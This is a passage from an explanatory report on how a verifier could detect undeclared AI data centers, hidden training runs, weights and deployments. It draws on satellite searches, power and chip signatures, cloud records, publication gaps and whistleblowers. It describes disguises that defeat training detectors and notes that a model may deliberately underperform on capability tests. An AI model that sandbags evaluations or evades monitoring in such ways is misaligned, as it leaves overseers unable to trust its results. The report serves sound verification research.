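| 100 | 0.1 MW | A few small air-conditioning units | A 12-meter container | Mid-size businesses with refrigeration or round-the-clock operations |

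The largest size is similar to the sites in Epoch AI's survey. One building at Abilene, for example, can hold about 127,000 H100-equivalents. One kilowatt per chip is probably too low for a cluster this big. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026) estimates that 100,000 H100s need about 150 megawatts once servers and network equipment are included.

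The cooling equipment of a data center with 10,000 H100-equivalents looks too big for its building. In the United States, 43% of commercial buildings larger than about 18,500 square meters have a cooling tower, compared with 3% of smaller ones. Koopmanschap and Barten therefore consider a group of cooling towers beside a 2,000-square-meter building anomalous.

A country with a million small commercial buildings would still have 30,000 with cooling towers if it matched the American rate of 3%. Most should be easy to rule out in a good image, because ordinary commercial buildings tend to have small units on the roof, while a 10-megawatt site needs tall units on the ground. These tall units make economic sense only above 5 to 10 megawatts.

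A site with 1,000 H100-equivalents uses the same kind of chillers as a hotel. About 3% of American commercial buildings have central chillers, but these tend to be large buildings and contain 19% of all commercial floor space. A site with 100 H100-equivalents uses a type of cooling unit found on 43% of commercial buildings, so its cooling has no distinctive feature to look for.

Electricity records have the same problem. A data center draws a high, steady load, while demand at most commercial buildings rises and falls. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate by Pilz and Heim that the world has 335 to 1,325 data centers above 10 megawatts, and 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts. The estimate for the larger sites is probably too low because it misses some Chinese facilities and companies' private data centers.

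Some proposed limits are far too low to enforce by searching for buildings. Scher and colleagues would prohibit more than 16 H100-equivalents (two ordinary eight-chip servers) outside monitored facilities. They would locate such small clusters by combining sources such as supply-chain records, mandatory reporting, power monitoring, informants and challenge inspections (visits to a suspected site at another party's request).

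### One classifier and four misses

The main evidence that satellite searches work above 10 megawatts comes from an image classifier that the researcher Joshua Clymer released in 2025. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, it recognized every data center above 10 megawatts in its sample. It missed four others, with capacities of 3.2, 1.2, 0.5 and 0.5 megawatts. One of the smallest was a university cluster.

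Those four were the only sites below 10 megawatts in the sample, which is too few to show that small sites are undetectable. A classifier that finds half of all small sites would still miss all four about 6% of the time. The sample also had no sites between 3.2 and 10 megawatts, so detection might start to fail anywhere in that range.

The perfect score above 10 megawatts is also hard to interpret, because Koopmanschap and Barten do not say how many large sites the classifier found. If it found ten out of ten, the true miss rate could still be as high as 26%, at the usual 95% confidence level. If it found 100 out of 100, the miss rate could be at most about 3%. The score also doesn't show how many false alarms there were, since a classifier that flagged every building would detect every data center too.

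Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that their 10,000-chip figure rests on this single analysis. It shows that analysts can detect sites of that size, but not how small a site they could detect with more effort or better images. Intelligence agencies may already do better than published research. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, recommends that agencies develop ways to monitor AI computing without the other side's cooperation.

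### Look-alikes and combined evidence

Cryptocurrency mines are perhaps the most troublesome look-alikes, because they are also buildings full of computers that run day and night. The US Energy Information Administration has identified 137 in the United States, with a combined capacity of 10,275 megawatts. That averages 75 megawatts each, more than the undeclared cluster in the worked case would need.

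Smelters, paper mills and chemical plants also draw steady power, but an analyst can usually recognize them from above. However, Scher and Thiergart think satellites are unlikely to distinguish AI data centers from other kinds. They suggest adding infrared images, since a working data center may stay within a narrow temperature range all day. These images would help exclude a warehouse, but probably not a cryptocurrency mine.

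Combining different kinds of evidence can shorten the list of suspects. Koopmanschap and Barten recommend pairing images with power records because a site that looks ordinary from above may still use an unusual amount of electricity. This table extends the earlier example, assuming that each method flags the hidden site 90% of the time and an ordinary building 10% of the time, and that their errors are independent:

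| Inspectors visit a building if | Chance that the hidden site is on the list | Ordinary buildings on the list | Time to visit them all |
|---|---|---|---|
| One method flags it | 90% | 1,000 | 56 years |
| Two methods both flag it | 81% | 100 | 5.6 years |
| Three methods all flag it | 73% | 10 | 7 months |
| Either of two methods flags it | 99% | 1,900 | 106 years |

Requiring two methods to agree makes the list manageable, but a party can stay off it by defeating either one. If concealment reduced each method's chance of flagging the site from 90% to 30%, both would flag it only 9% of the time. Accepting a flag from either method would raise the chance to 51%, but inspectors would again have 1,900 ordinary buildings to visit.

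The assumption of independent errors is also too optimistic. Suppose 200 of the 10,000 buildings are cryptocurrency mines or similar facilities that both methods always flag. Both methods would then flag about 300 ordinary buildings instead of 100. Another measurement of heat or electricity would not rule out the mines, because they do use that much power.

To rule out undeclared data centers, the verifier needs evidence such as business records or a visit. Baker and colleagues note that data centers need many specialized components besides chips, so suppliers' documents could help reveal undeclared sites. They also expect satellite images and open sources to work best together with inspections of suspect sites. Ground sensors can pick up a facility's vibration, noise and electromagnetic emissions, but only from nearby, so they can help confirm a suspicion but are almost useless for searching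 a whole country.

### Can a large data center stay secret?

Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* argues that large sites are hard to hide. A rack of modern AI chips can use more than 100 kilowatts, about ten times as much as a rack in an ordinary data center, and the heat has to go outdoors through equipment that is "hard to miss." Vetting everyone who works on construction is also difficult. The Abilene site had about 3,000 workers from several organizations in July 2025. Epoch AI therefore considers the popular comparison between AI development and the Manhattan Project, the secret American effort to build the atomic bomb, "somewhat inapt."

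Koopmanschap and Barten are less confident. They agree that hiding 100,000 H100-equivalents would be difficult, but they don't think a verifier could rule out a deliberately hidden site with 10,000 to 100,000. They think concealment would make satellite images, aerial surveillance and power monitoring less effective, even at the upper end of that range.

The disagreement is partly about size. Epoch AI is writing about gigawatt-scale projects, and the worked case's 42 megawatts is 5% of Abilene's IT power. If the construction workforce shrank in proportion, the smaller site would need about 150 people instead of 3,000. This comparison is crude, but a state would find the smaller workforce much easier to vet.

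Epoch AI's own searches also rely heavily on clues from the owner or the press. Epoch AI usually learns about a site from a company announcement, a news report, social media or an existing database, then uses images to find the exact location. For example, after the *New York Times* reported that Amazon was building data centers in Mississippi, Epoch AI's analysts searched Madison County for freshly cleared land and recognized the buildings because they resembled an Amazon site in Indiana. A party hiding a site would try not to leave such clues.

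The same analysts found some sites without having a tip about them. While looking for part of Meta's Prometheus data center in a business park in New Albany, Ohio, they came across sites belonging to Amazon and Microsoft. Finding sites this way is closer to what a verifier would have to do, although nobody was hiding those buildings and the search covered a small area.

Epoch AI's coverage has improved quickly. Its catalog had 13 American sites with about 15% of the world's AI computing capacity in November 2025, and it covered about 46% in December 2026. But many openly operated data centers are still missing from the catalog, so a secret one would not stand out just by being unlisted.

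There is also little evidence that concealment works. Koopmanschap and Barten list active concealment as under-investigated and conclude only that they can't rule it out. Neither side has tested its view on a site whose owner was trying to hide it. Governments could learn more from a blind trial in which one agency searched for a facility that another had tried to conceal.

A verifier's best chance of finding an undeclared data center may come before it starts operating. Teague and colleagues found that optical and radar satellites would be most effective at detecting an underwater data center during construction and maintenance. On land, Epoch AI uses free, frequent images from the European Sentinel-2 satellites to spot land clearing and new buildings, then buys sharper images to identify the equipment.

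### Finding the 42-megawatt cluster

Excluding cooling, the undeclared cluster in the worked case would draw about 42 megawatts with H100s, 26 with B200s, or 67 with Huawei chips as inefficient as those at Horinger.

All of these are well above 10 megawatts, so a classifier like Clymer's would probably recognize the site if the party didn't try to hide it. But 32,000 H100-equivalents is within the range where Koopmanschap and Barten can't rule out successful concealment. Open sources are a weak backup at this size because Epoch AI's catalog favors larger sites.

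To fit the cluster into 10 megawatts, a party would need chips that do about 2.6 times as much computation per megawatt as those at Abilene. Computing capacity per megawatt at the record-holding sites has grown by a factor of about 1.4 each year. If that reflects more efficient chips and continues, the cluster could need less than 10 megawatts in two to three years.

The search is easier if a chip registry has already shown that 32,000 chips are missing. If the verifier assumes they are all at one site, it can ignore buildings with too little power to run them. Suppose this leaves 500 candidates, including data centers, cryptocurrency mines and factories. With the same error rates as before, two independent methods would both flag about five ordinary buildings, and there would be an 81% chance that both flag the hidden site.

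At 18 visits a year, inspectors could make four visits during the 90-day run. If the list contains the hidden site and five ordinary buildings, and the inspectors choose at random, they have a two-thirds chance of visiting the hidden site before the run ends. Combined with the 81% chance that the site is on the list, this gives a 54% chance of catching the run in progress.

An earlier start would help inspectors. Colossus 1 reportedly took 122 days to build, which is very fast for a large data center. If analysts flagged the undeclared site at the start of a similar construction period, inspectors would have 212 days before the run ended. That is enough time for ten visits, so they could check all six buildings, and their chance of success would rise to 81%. But if concealment cut each method's chance of flagging the site to 30%, the site would be on the list only 9% of the time, and extra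 visits to the other buildings would not help.

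## Traces of training runs, data, weights, deployments and capabilities

A verifier can find a building full of chips without knowing what the chips are doing. Training runs, data, weights, deployments and capabilities consist of activity or information, and most of their traces are faint outside the building. How much a verifier can learn depends on whether it watches from a distance, meters the site's power supply, has instruments inside the cluster, or has the developer's cooperation.

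### The rhythm of a training run

In each step of a training run, the chips compute at high power, then draw less while they exchange results. Because thousands of chips do this together, the whole site's power use rises and falls about once a second. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* models a drop of about 30% during each exchange. Answering users' questions doesn't produce this pattern, because requests start and finish at different times.

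The beat drifts when chips overheat or network links slow down, so a test for one fixed frequency can miss it. The paper's detector uses a method from sonar that follows a drifting tone. The detector needs a meter that takes at least two readings a second and averages each over no more than half a second. An ordinary billing meter, which may record one reading every 15 minutes, would be too slow.

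Instruments closer to the chip pick up more detail. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a current probe around the power cables of one Nvidia H200 and measured the current ten million times a second. They recorded 17 language models and 25 non-AI workloads, then tested whether a classifier could recognize training on models that were not in its own training data. The clearest sign of training was a brief drop in current when the chip updates the weights, probably because memory speed limits this operation.

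In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) read the chip's own sensors once a second. Over five rounds, they invented ways to disguise training and retrained their classifier to detect the disguised runs. They considered two kinds of cheater, a customer deceiving a cloud company and an owner deceiving a regulator. An owner controls the software that reports the readings, so the regulator would also need chips with tamper-resistant reporting. An external probe avoids that problem, but inspectors have to install and guard it.

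These three studies test whether a chip is training. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) instead tests whether a chip is doing what its operator declared. Kimpson recorded the supply current of an H200 while it processed prompts, generated text and sat idle, then used only those recordings to build a detector that flags anything that looks different.

| Study | Instrument | Recordings | Overall result | Result against deliberate disguise |
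|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* | Site power meter | Simulated five-minute traces | Detected at least 96% of undisguised training, with 1% false alarms | The best disguise hid 73% of traces, but a day of monitoring caught at least 87% of such runs |
| Gargiulo and Kulp | Probe on one chip's power cables | 1,610 five-second traces, 680 of them disguised | 97% accuracy on undisguised work | At least 99% for three disguises; 48–88% for a fourth, or at least 98% with an extra rule |
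| Rahman and Tajdari | Sensors inside the chip | 1,404 runs on nine chip models | 98.2% accuracy | 43–87% for the hardest unfamiliar disguises |
| Kimpson | Probe on one chip's power cables | 23.4 hours | One alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work | Caught all 188 hidden episodes |

No study in the table measured a frontier training run. The site-meter results come from a simulation whose model of inference has not been checked against real measurements. The other experiments used at most eight chips at a time. The researchers also designed the disguises themselves, and Kimpson's did not adapt to the detector, so a state with years to prepare might disguise its training better.

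Disguising a training run is inefficient, however. For each token (a word or part of one), training takes about three times as much computation as inference, and an operator can move that extra work around in time but can't remove it. The disguises that Gargiulo and Kulp tested slowed training by 28–69%. The best disguise against the site meter needed 93% more computation in a small-scale test. In the worked case, that increase would take the run from 69 million chip-hours to about 134 million, or 6.2% of what the party declared, making it easier to notice in the accounts.

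A false-alarm rate of 1% per five-minute trace would produce about 58 false alarms a day across the 20 sites. If the verifier instead combines each day's traces and accepts a rate of 0.1% per site per day, it can expect about two false alarms across all the sites in 90 days.

A real alarm shows only that something at the site has a rhythm like training. Servers that only read prompts can produce such a rhythm, and so can the chips' own power controls. Batteries that protect the grid from power swings could flatten the rhythm, in which case the verifier would need a meter between the batteries and the chips. In the worked case, the party may train below the threshold without declaring it, so the verifier has to find out how large a run is as well as whether one is taking place.

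### Why power is a poor measure of quantity

Power readings are much worse at showing how much computation took place. In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) measured the energy per operation on Nvidia A100 chips and found that it varied by a factor of about 25, mainly with the precision of the numbers. Even at a fixed precision, it varied by a factor of two depending on the data. An operator could declare work that seems to need a lot of energy, do it with less, and use the difference for something else.

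In the worst case, the meter could not rule out hidden work equal to 116% of what the machine could do at its declared precision. The figure can exceed 100% because hidden work might use a faster number format. In a test, the researchers hid work equal to 41% of capacity.

The limit falls sharply, to 5.9%, if the verifier can rerun the declared work on its own chips and several other favorable assumptions hold. For the million declared chips, that is still about 4.5 × 10^26 operations in 90 days, more than four runs at the threshold. These limits are deliberately pessimistic, but they suggest that power meters should supplement a count of chip-hours, not replace it.

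Kimpson's detector has a different weakness because it depends on complete and honest recordings of the declared work. With one faulty set of recordings, it missed all 188 hidden episodes and raised no alarms, so its output looked the same as if there had been nothing to find. Inspectors can expose such a failure by running some known training. The working detector flagged all of it, and the faulty one flagged 0.17%. Inspectors also need to supervise the original recordings, because if an operator trained a model during them, the detector would treat training as declared work.

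### Traffic and memory inside the cluster

Network traffic shows which chips are working together. *LLMPrism* (2025) describes a tool that identifies training jobs among tens of thousands of chips by looking at which chips send data to each other. It then uses the timing of the traffic to reconstruct what each chip did. The tool is meant to help operators find faults in their own training jobs, so its results are weak evidence of how well it would work against an operator trying to mislead it.

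Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* distinguishes two networks in a cluster. Chips exchange intermediate results over the back-end network, while prompts, answers and files pass through the front-end network. The back-end is faster and harder to tap, and the numbers on it mean little by themselves. Cankaya would therefore tap the front-end and have the site keep the original data, with hashes to prevent later changes. Secure computers at the site would rerun random samples to check that the declared work produced the recorded traffic.

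The verifier could limit the traffic instead of reading it. Scher and Thiergart suggest giving a group of, say, 128 chips fast links to one another but a very slow link to the outside. If the group generated 500,000 tokens a second at four bytes each, the text would need only 16 megabits per second. The trillion-weight training run described earlier needed 1.6 terabits per second between groups, 100,000 times as much. The limit would interfere with services that send images or video, and it would be less effective against training methods that communicate less.

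Memory contents can also help show whether a chip is training a model or answering questions, because only training requires the chip to store changes to the weights as well as the weights themselves. Scher and Thiergart describe a secure processor that could compare a chip's memory with the declared workload. This is highly intrusive, since the memory also contains the developer's most valuable secrets.

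### Runs split across cloud accounts

A developer who rents chips could divide a large run among several accounts or cloud companies so that each part stays below a reporting threshold. Seferis and Fist (2026), in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*, propose a way to add the parts up again:

1. Cloud companies record each job's total operations, its speed and the bandwidth between its servers. They do not look at the customer's code.
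2. A job that exceeds limits on all three counts as training, and a job that exceeds any one of them counts as possible training. For a threshold of 10^26 operations, Seferis and Fist suggest a limit of 10^24 on a single job, which is about 320 chips for 90 days in the worked case.
3. The companies report these jobs to a central body, using customer identifiers instead of names.
4. The central body adds up each customer's consecutive jobs, along with simultaneous jobs that exchange a lot of data.
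5. If the combined job is too large or too fast, inspectors investigate.

The method doesn't need to recognize training precisely. Adding fake activity to a job can't reduce the operations or bandwidth that training requires. Large inference services would also exceed the limits, but Seferis and Fist accept these false alarms because few customers operate at that scale.

The method rests on a step-by-step argument and has not been tested on real cloud records. Its proponents acknowledge that it would fail if the parts of a run could train with almost no communication. Experiments have cut communication by a factor of 500, but only with four servers of eight chips each and models of up to a billion weights. With the same reduction, each group in the trillion-weight example would still send about 3 petabytes in 90 days, which should be obvious in a cloud company's records.

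A larger problem is that the method relies on cloud companies to report honestly and to know which accounts belong to the same customer. This is reasonable when a government is looking for a dishonest customer, but not when the companies' own government is the suspect, as in the worked case.

### Data

The text for a large training run takes up so little space that no satellite or power meter could detect it. Training requires about six operations per weight for each token, so 10^26 operations can train a model with a trillion weights on about 17 trillion tokens. At four bytes each, the tokens take up about 67 terabytes, which fits on a few hard disks.

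Data collection is easier to notice. A crawler, a program that downloads web pages in bulk, shows up in the logs of the sites it visits. But neither these logs nor a publisher's license shows what the developer did with the material. Search engines crawl the same pages, and developers discard much of what they collect. If a developer's own models generate the data, there may be no outside record.

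The finished model can also reveal something about its data. If it reproduces an obscure document, its training data probably included a copy, although perhaps only as a quotation elsewhere. *TranScope* (2026) reports that a processor also behaves differently when a model processes familiar text. In small language models, the difference in power use grew from 2.6% to 4.5% as the models got larger. A classifier using the processor's performance counters separated familiar from unfamiliar sentences with 98% accuracy. However, the unfamiliar sentences were a different kind of text, so the classifier may have detected the kind of text rather than its familiarity. A verifier would also need to choose which texts to test, so the method could help confirm a suspicion but could not list the training data.

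### Weights

A two-terabyte file of weights takes about 27 minutes to send over a 10-gigabit link. Such a transfer would stand out at a site that only sends text, because it is the size of about 500 billion tokens. At an ordinary data center, the verifier couldn't tell it from a backup because of encryption. The verifier also has to control which disks leave the building.

The verifier can again start with power to find out which model a chip is running. *Energon* (2025) reports that different language models produced distinct power patterns on an Nvidia A40, depending on features such as the number of layers. Because these patterns reflect a model's design, two models with the same design but different training would probably look alike, even if only one were dangerous.

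A model's answers can give more specific evidence of which model is running. With controlled access to the weights, a verifier can rerun a recorded prompt and check whether the declared model gives the recorded answer. Without the weights, the verifier can only compare answers to many prompts with those of a known model. Close agreement suggests a common origin, but a developer may have trained a separate model on the known model's answers. Differences don't prove that two models are unrelated, because a little extra training can change many answers.

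### Deployments and internal use

A verifier can question a public model from outside. With access to the site, it can also observe prompts arriving and answers leaving, but it may misidentify this work. Kimpson tried a published classifier that Gargiulo and Kulp had trained on disguised examples. The classifier labeled every recording of prompt-reading as training.

The reverse mistake, taking training for inference, may become more common. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* warns that the signatures of the two may converge. In reinforcement learning, for example, a model generates many attempts at a problem before the developer updates its weights, so inference makes up much of the training.

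Leading developers hold stronger models than they sell, so the most important deployments may be internal. A public release leaves evidence outside the developer's control, because customers send prompts across the internet, researchers test the model, competitors study it and victims report misuse. None of this evidence exists when only the developer's staff use a model.

Suppose the party in the worked case uses 10,000 of its million chips to run an unreleased model that writes code for the party's researchers. The chips draw about 13 megawatts, 1% of the declared total, and from outside they look the same as chips serving customers. If each chip writes 1,000 tokens a second, all 10,000 together produce only 320 megabits of text per second. None of that text has to leave the building if it is used only there.

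Instruments inside the cluster narrow this gap, because a probe that measures electrical current works the same way whoever is using the model. Cankaya considers a rule requiring approval even for internal-only deployment, and the verifier would check compliance by rerunning samples of the work. Without such measures, the main witnesses are the staff, whom Baker and colleagues would reach through whistleblower programs and interviews.

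A verifier who tests only released products is usually testing older models. Even if none of them can design a weapon, the developer may have an unreleased model that can. The agreement in the worked case partly avoids this problem because the training run triggers the duty to declare, whether or not the party releases the model.

### Capabilities

Scher and Thiergart identify three difficulties in testing another country's model: making sure it is the right model, protecting both sides' secrets, and having tests that measure what matters. A trusted execution environment, a protected area of a chip that runs only code both sides have approved, could help with the first two by confirming that the tested weights are the ones in use without revealing them. Scher and Thiergart doubt that existing chips are secure enough against a determined state, and better chips would not make the tests more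 informative.

A model's score also depends on its scaffold, the software that lets it use tools or work through a task in stages. The same weights may fail a task alone but succeed with a good scaffold, so Cankaya proposes that developers register scaffolds along with models. If the answers were not in the training data, a high score is stronger evidence than a low one, because a low score may only reflect the testers' poor tools or deliberate underperformance by the model.

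Observers can see a model's effects in the world without access to the model or its developer. A wave of unusually skillful cyberattacks or a run of unexpected scientific results might reveal an unannounced model. But this evidence appears only after the model is in use, and the cause could instead be another developer's model or skilled people working without one.

| Layer | Signature | Access needed | Chief ambiguity |
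|---|---|---|---|
| Training runs | Power rhythm | Meter at the site or probe on the chips | Other repetitive work, or a permitted run |
| Training runs | Traffic between chips, memory contents | Inside the cluster | Training that consists largely of inference |
| Training runs | Saved checkpoints | Developer's cooperation | Covers only runs the developer admits to |
| Training runs split across accounts | Combined size and communication of cloud jobs | Cloud companies' records | Large inference jobs; separate accounts with no known link |
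| Data | Crawler logs, sales contracts | Records of websites and sellers | Collecting data is not the same as training on it |
| Data | Recited passages | Ability to question the model | The model may have seen a quotation elsewhere |
| Weights | Large outgoing transfers | Monitor on the site's network | Other large files |
| Weights | Answers that match a known model | Public interface; for an exact check, the weights | Separate training on the known model's answers |
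| Public deployments | Website or programming interface, user traffic | Remote | Says nothing about unreleased models |
| Internal deployments | Inference load, accounts from staff | Inside the cluster, or contact with staff | Looks like ordinary customer service |
| Capabilities | Test results | Public interface; for unreleased models, the developer's cooperation | A low score may reflect a weak test |
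| Capabilities | Effects in the world | Remote | Several possible causes |

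## Reading hiring, publications and the movement of staff

Training a frontier model takes researchers and engineers, and some of what they do is visible from abroad, such as publishing papers, filing patents, answering job advertisements and changing employers. The best-known inference from such evidence dates from 1942, when a Soviet physicist concluded from a gap in foreign journals that the United States was secretly working on an atomic bomb.

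### The missing fission papers

In 1940 Georgy Flerov and Konstantin Petrzhak discovered that uranium nuclei sometimes split spontaneously. Flerov joined the army after the German invasion and, according to the encyclopedia article *Flerov, Georgii Nikolaevich*, followed foreign research on uranium in his spare moments. He noticed that articles that had appeared regularly before the war had stopped, and concluded that other countries were keeping the work secret because they were building a bomb. A 1995 review in The New York Review of Books recounts that he wrote to Stalin in April 1942 to urge a Soviet program.

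The lack of American response to Flerov's own discovery may also have been a clue. The physicist Herbert York, quoted by the bookseller JF Ptak Science Books, reported that a Soviet colleague, Igor Golovin, considered this one of the things that convinced the Soviets. The testimony is second-hand, but the reasoning is good, because physicists would normally hurry to follow up such an important result.

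Fission research was such a small field in 1939 that it was easy to notice when scientists stopped publishing. According to Weart's *Scientists with a secret* (1976), only two groups in the world were doing the key experiment on whether fission releases neutrons early that year. Nearly all important American physics papers passed through one editor, so a reader could follow the field through a few journals and knew which authors to expect.

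Physicists also had strong reasons to publish. In 1939 Leo Szilard, a Hungarian refugee in New York, asked French physicists to hold back their results. Frédéric Joliot's team refused because they feared that rivals would publish first and that the team would then struggle to get money for work on nuclear power.

In June 1940, Gregory Breit of the University of Wisconsin began asking journal editors to send papers on fission to his committee before printing them. Within a few weeks, the committee controlled all American publication on the subject. Papers in other areas of physics kept appearing, so a general wartime slowdown could not explain the gap in fission papers.

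But Flerov's conclusion would have been premature in 1940. Breit's committee consisted of physicists acting without the government, whose own uranium committee was almost inactive. Roosevelt approved work on a bomb only in October 1941, the historian David Holloway explains in the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *David Holloway’s Interview* (2018). In other countries, too, silence was a poor guide to what the government was doing:

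| Country | Why publication on fission stopped or slowed | Government's decision |
|---|---|---|
| Germany | Scientists withheld papers after war began in September 1939 | Essentially decided not to build a bomb |
| Britain | Scientists withheld papers after war began in September 1939 | Decided to build one in late summer 1941 |
| United States | Physicists censored themselves from mid-1940 | Approved work on a bomb in October 1941 |
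| Soviet Union | Most physicists moved to other war work in 1941 | Started a project in September 1942 |

An American who applied Flerov's reasoning to Germany would have concluded correctly that the Germans were studying fission, but wrongly that they were building a bomb. In the Soviet Union, an absence of papers in late 1941 would have meant that hardly anyone was working on fission.

Historians are also unsure how much Flerov's letter mattered. A British government report concluding that a bomb was feasible had reached Moscow through a spy in October 1941, six months before he wrote to Stalin. The report was far more informative than the missing papers, because it estimated how much uranium a bomb needed and how long the work would take. Yet Lavrentiy Beria, the head of the secret police, suspected disinformation, and Moscow did nothing with it at first. The two kinds of evidence were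 stronger together than either was alone, because faking a gap in publications across a whole field takes many more people than forging a document.

### A baseline for AI

The IAEA uses scientific literature in a similar way, to check whether a state's published research fits the nuclear program it has declared. For AI, a verifier could work through four steps:

1. **Record what is normal.** Before the agreement takes effect, analysts list the researchers who publish on large-scale training, with their employers and usual output. They also count each organization's job postings, papers and patents. Developers' own lists of contributors are a good start.
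2. **Look for departures.** Several authors from one team may fall silent, or move to a state laboratory. A company may advertise for engineers who can run very large clusters in a region where it has declared no site.
3. **Test innocent explanations.** Authors also stop publishing because they have changed fields, become managers or fallen ill. A company may be hiring for a new site that it intends to declare.
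4. **Check what remains by other means.** A group of unexplained job postings could tell analysts which region's satellite images to examine first.

The traces appear at different times. A party building an undeclared cluster has to recruit staff months before the training run starts, so hiring can give an early warning. Patent offices usually publish applications about 18 months after filing, too late to catch a 90-day run in progress. A missing paper is also a late sign, because analysts can notice it only after they would have expected the paper to appear.

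Job postings have a further weakness in the worked case, because the party already operates a million chips and could transfer experienced staff without advertising. Analysts might then see only that some employees had changed job titles or moved to another city.

### When companies stop publishing anyway

AI companies now publish less about their best models for commercial reasons, which makes silence much weaker evidence than it was in 1942. In its 2023 report on GPT-4, OpenAI named the people who worked on the model but withheld its size and training method, citing competition as well as safety. Joliot's team thought silence would cost them money, whereas an AI company can lose money by explaining its methods to competitors.

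Suppose a verifier follows 2,000 researchers, and a secret project recruits 100 of them, who all stop publishing. If 10% of researchers stop publishing in an ordinary year, the verifier would expect 200 silent researchers without the project and would find about 290 with it. If commercial secrecy already keeps 60% of them silent, the verifier would expect 1,200 and find about 1,240. A change in company policy that raised ordinary silence from 60% to 62% would produce the same count.

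Comparing who stops publishing can help distinguish between the explanations. If a whole company stops after releasing a profitable product, commercial secrecy is the likely reason. That explanation is less convincing when one team stops while colleagues doing equally valuable work continue to publish, or when university researchers stop publishing on a single topic. Even then, the team may be working on a permitted military project or a training run below the threshold.

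Travel limits are similarly ambiguous. Since 2025, news outlets have reported that China is restricting foreign travel by some leading AI researchers. A government might do this to protect a secret project, or to stop foreign companies from recruiting its experts or learning trade secrets. A new restriction on one small group would be more informative than a rule for the whole industry, because analysts could ask what its members have in common.

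Flerov's method may work better in hardware security, which still resembles the fission research of 1940. A party that wanted to tamper with chips or their activity logs would probably need experts in this field. One academic interviewed by Baker and colleagues estimated that the United States has 100 to 200 of them, including graduate students, and thought that perhaps a handful of American groups do very good research on attacking hardware. Another estimated that Europe has at least 200 serious researchers. A verifier could track this many people by name, although security researchers often keep their findings confidential for legitimate reasons.

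### What insiders can add

When an outsider notices that a team has stopped publishing, a member of the team can explain why. Whistleblower programs, interviews and national intelligence could be ready sooner than most of the technical methods that Baker and colleagues describe, because they are relatively simple, have precedents and don't need new hardware. They would also help protect the technical methods, since anyone who tampered with a power meter or a chip would probably need accomplices who might talk.

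Communication is the hardest part of a whistleblower program. Encrypted messages are little help to an employee whose employer has installed a camera over the desk or secretly taken control of the computer. Baker and colleagues therefore suggest face-to-face meetings:

1. The party regularly sends relevant employees to a nearby building that the verifier has secured.
2. Every visit lasts the same time, so the employer can't identify a whistleblower by the length of the conversation.
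3. The employee privately reads the declarations related to their own work and says whether they are accurate.
4. Both sides agree in advance which questions the verifier may ask, to protect trade secrets.

Employees can reveal a violation without knowing about it. A network technician, for example, might notice that a declaration leaves out a hall where they installed cables. The party could try to send the wrong people, but the baseline of names helps the verifier catch this. The verifier can compare the visitors with published papers and social media, and test whether they know what someone in their job should know.

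Unlike whistleblowers, people being interviewed may reveal something unintentionally. If the party has told its employees to lie, their accounts may contradict one another. Better lie detectors might make interviews more reliable, but Baker and colleagues do not recommend developing them because governments could abuse the technology.

Intelligence agencies can recruit sources or intercept messages without the other side's permission. Baker and colleagues note that the IAEA has often learned of violations from national intelligence agencies. But other states may be unable to check the evidence, especially if the intelligence agency won't reveal its source.

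Scher and Thiergart judge whistleblower programs and interviews likely to be effective, and point to strong precedent. Baker and colleagues are less certain, because a party could restrict the work to a small group of loyal, closely watched people. Their doubt seems justified for the worked case, where a whistleblower might be reporting their own government to a foreign one. In one cited precedent, the US Securities and Exchange Commission awarded whistleblowers about $600 million in 2023, but those people were reporting companies to a government that wanted the information.

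Some agreements would have little to rely on besides evidence such as hiring, publications and the movement of staff. Scher and colleagues want to restrict research that advances toward superintelligence, and would check compliance partly through interviews and whistleblowers. A researcher can develop a better training algorithm with few chips, so counting chips would not show whether anyone was breaking the restriction.

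### How many people would know?

The number of chips doesn't determine the number of staff, but published lists of contributors give a rough idea. Baker and colleagues counted the names in three reports:

| Model or model family | Core contributors | All contributors |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 85 | 287 |
| Llama 3 | 222 | 529 |
| Gemini | 712 | 1,254 |

The companies define "contributor" differently, and their lists probably leave out the people who built and maintained the data centers. Llama 3 is the most useful comparison, because Meta trained it on about half as many H100s as the 32,000-chip cluster would have. Adding the earlier crude estimate of 150 construction workers to Llama 3's contributor count gives about 680 people. A secret project could be smaller, since it would need fewer people to turn the model into a product and could reuse methods its staff had already developed.

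Some early bomb projects were of similar size. Holloway told the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History that the German project probably involved about 1,000 people, and that the Soviet project was no larger in early 1945. By 1951, the Soviet project employed more than 600,000 people, many of them mining uranium or building plants. A party that already has its chips would not need to expand like this for a single training run, so its project could stay as small as the early bomb projects.

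The chance that somebody talks depends heavily on loyalty as well as on numbers. This table assumes that each person independently has either a 1% or a 0.1% chance of reporting the project:

| People who know enough to report it | Chance of at least one report at 1% each | Chance at 0.1% each |
|---|---|---|
| 680 (Llama 3's contributors and 150 builders) | 99.9% | 49% |
| 287 (GPT-4's contributors) | 94% | 25% |
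| 85 (GPT-4's core contributors) | 57% | 8% |
| 20 (a small team relying heavily on AI) | 18% | 2% |

The percentages are invented, and people's decisions are not independent. One arrest could frighten hundreds of potential witnesses into silence. Builders also know less than researchers. They could reveal an undeclared site, but probably not what its chips were doing.

### If AI systems do the research

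The case in the last row of the table may become more realistic as AI systems take over more of the programming and research. A party would then need to recruit fewer people and could choose the most loyal. Outside analysts would also have less to observe, because AI systems don't change employers or stop attending conferences.

Baker and colleagues expect some people to remain involved, including leaders, human overseers of AI systems, and workers who build and maintain data centers. A verifier might therefore learn more from electricians and suppliers than from researchers. Baker and colleagues also suggest that an agreement could require AI systems working as engineers to refuse to help with violations and to report them. Someone could remove that behavior but would then be another potential witness.

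### Risks to the people watched

A list of named researchers would help anyone who wanted to recruit, threaten or arrest them. The danger can be severe under a repressive government. According to The New York Review of Books, Stalin and Beria had a list of leading scientists to arrest if the Soviet bomb tests failed. An AI researcher suspected of talking to a foreign verifier might face similar treatment, and even an innocent one could come under suspicion after a long meeting.

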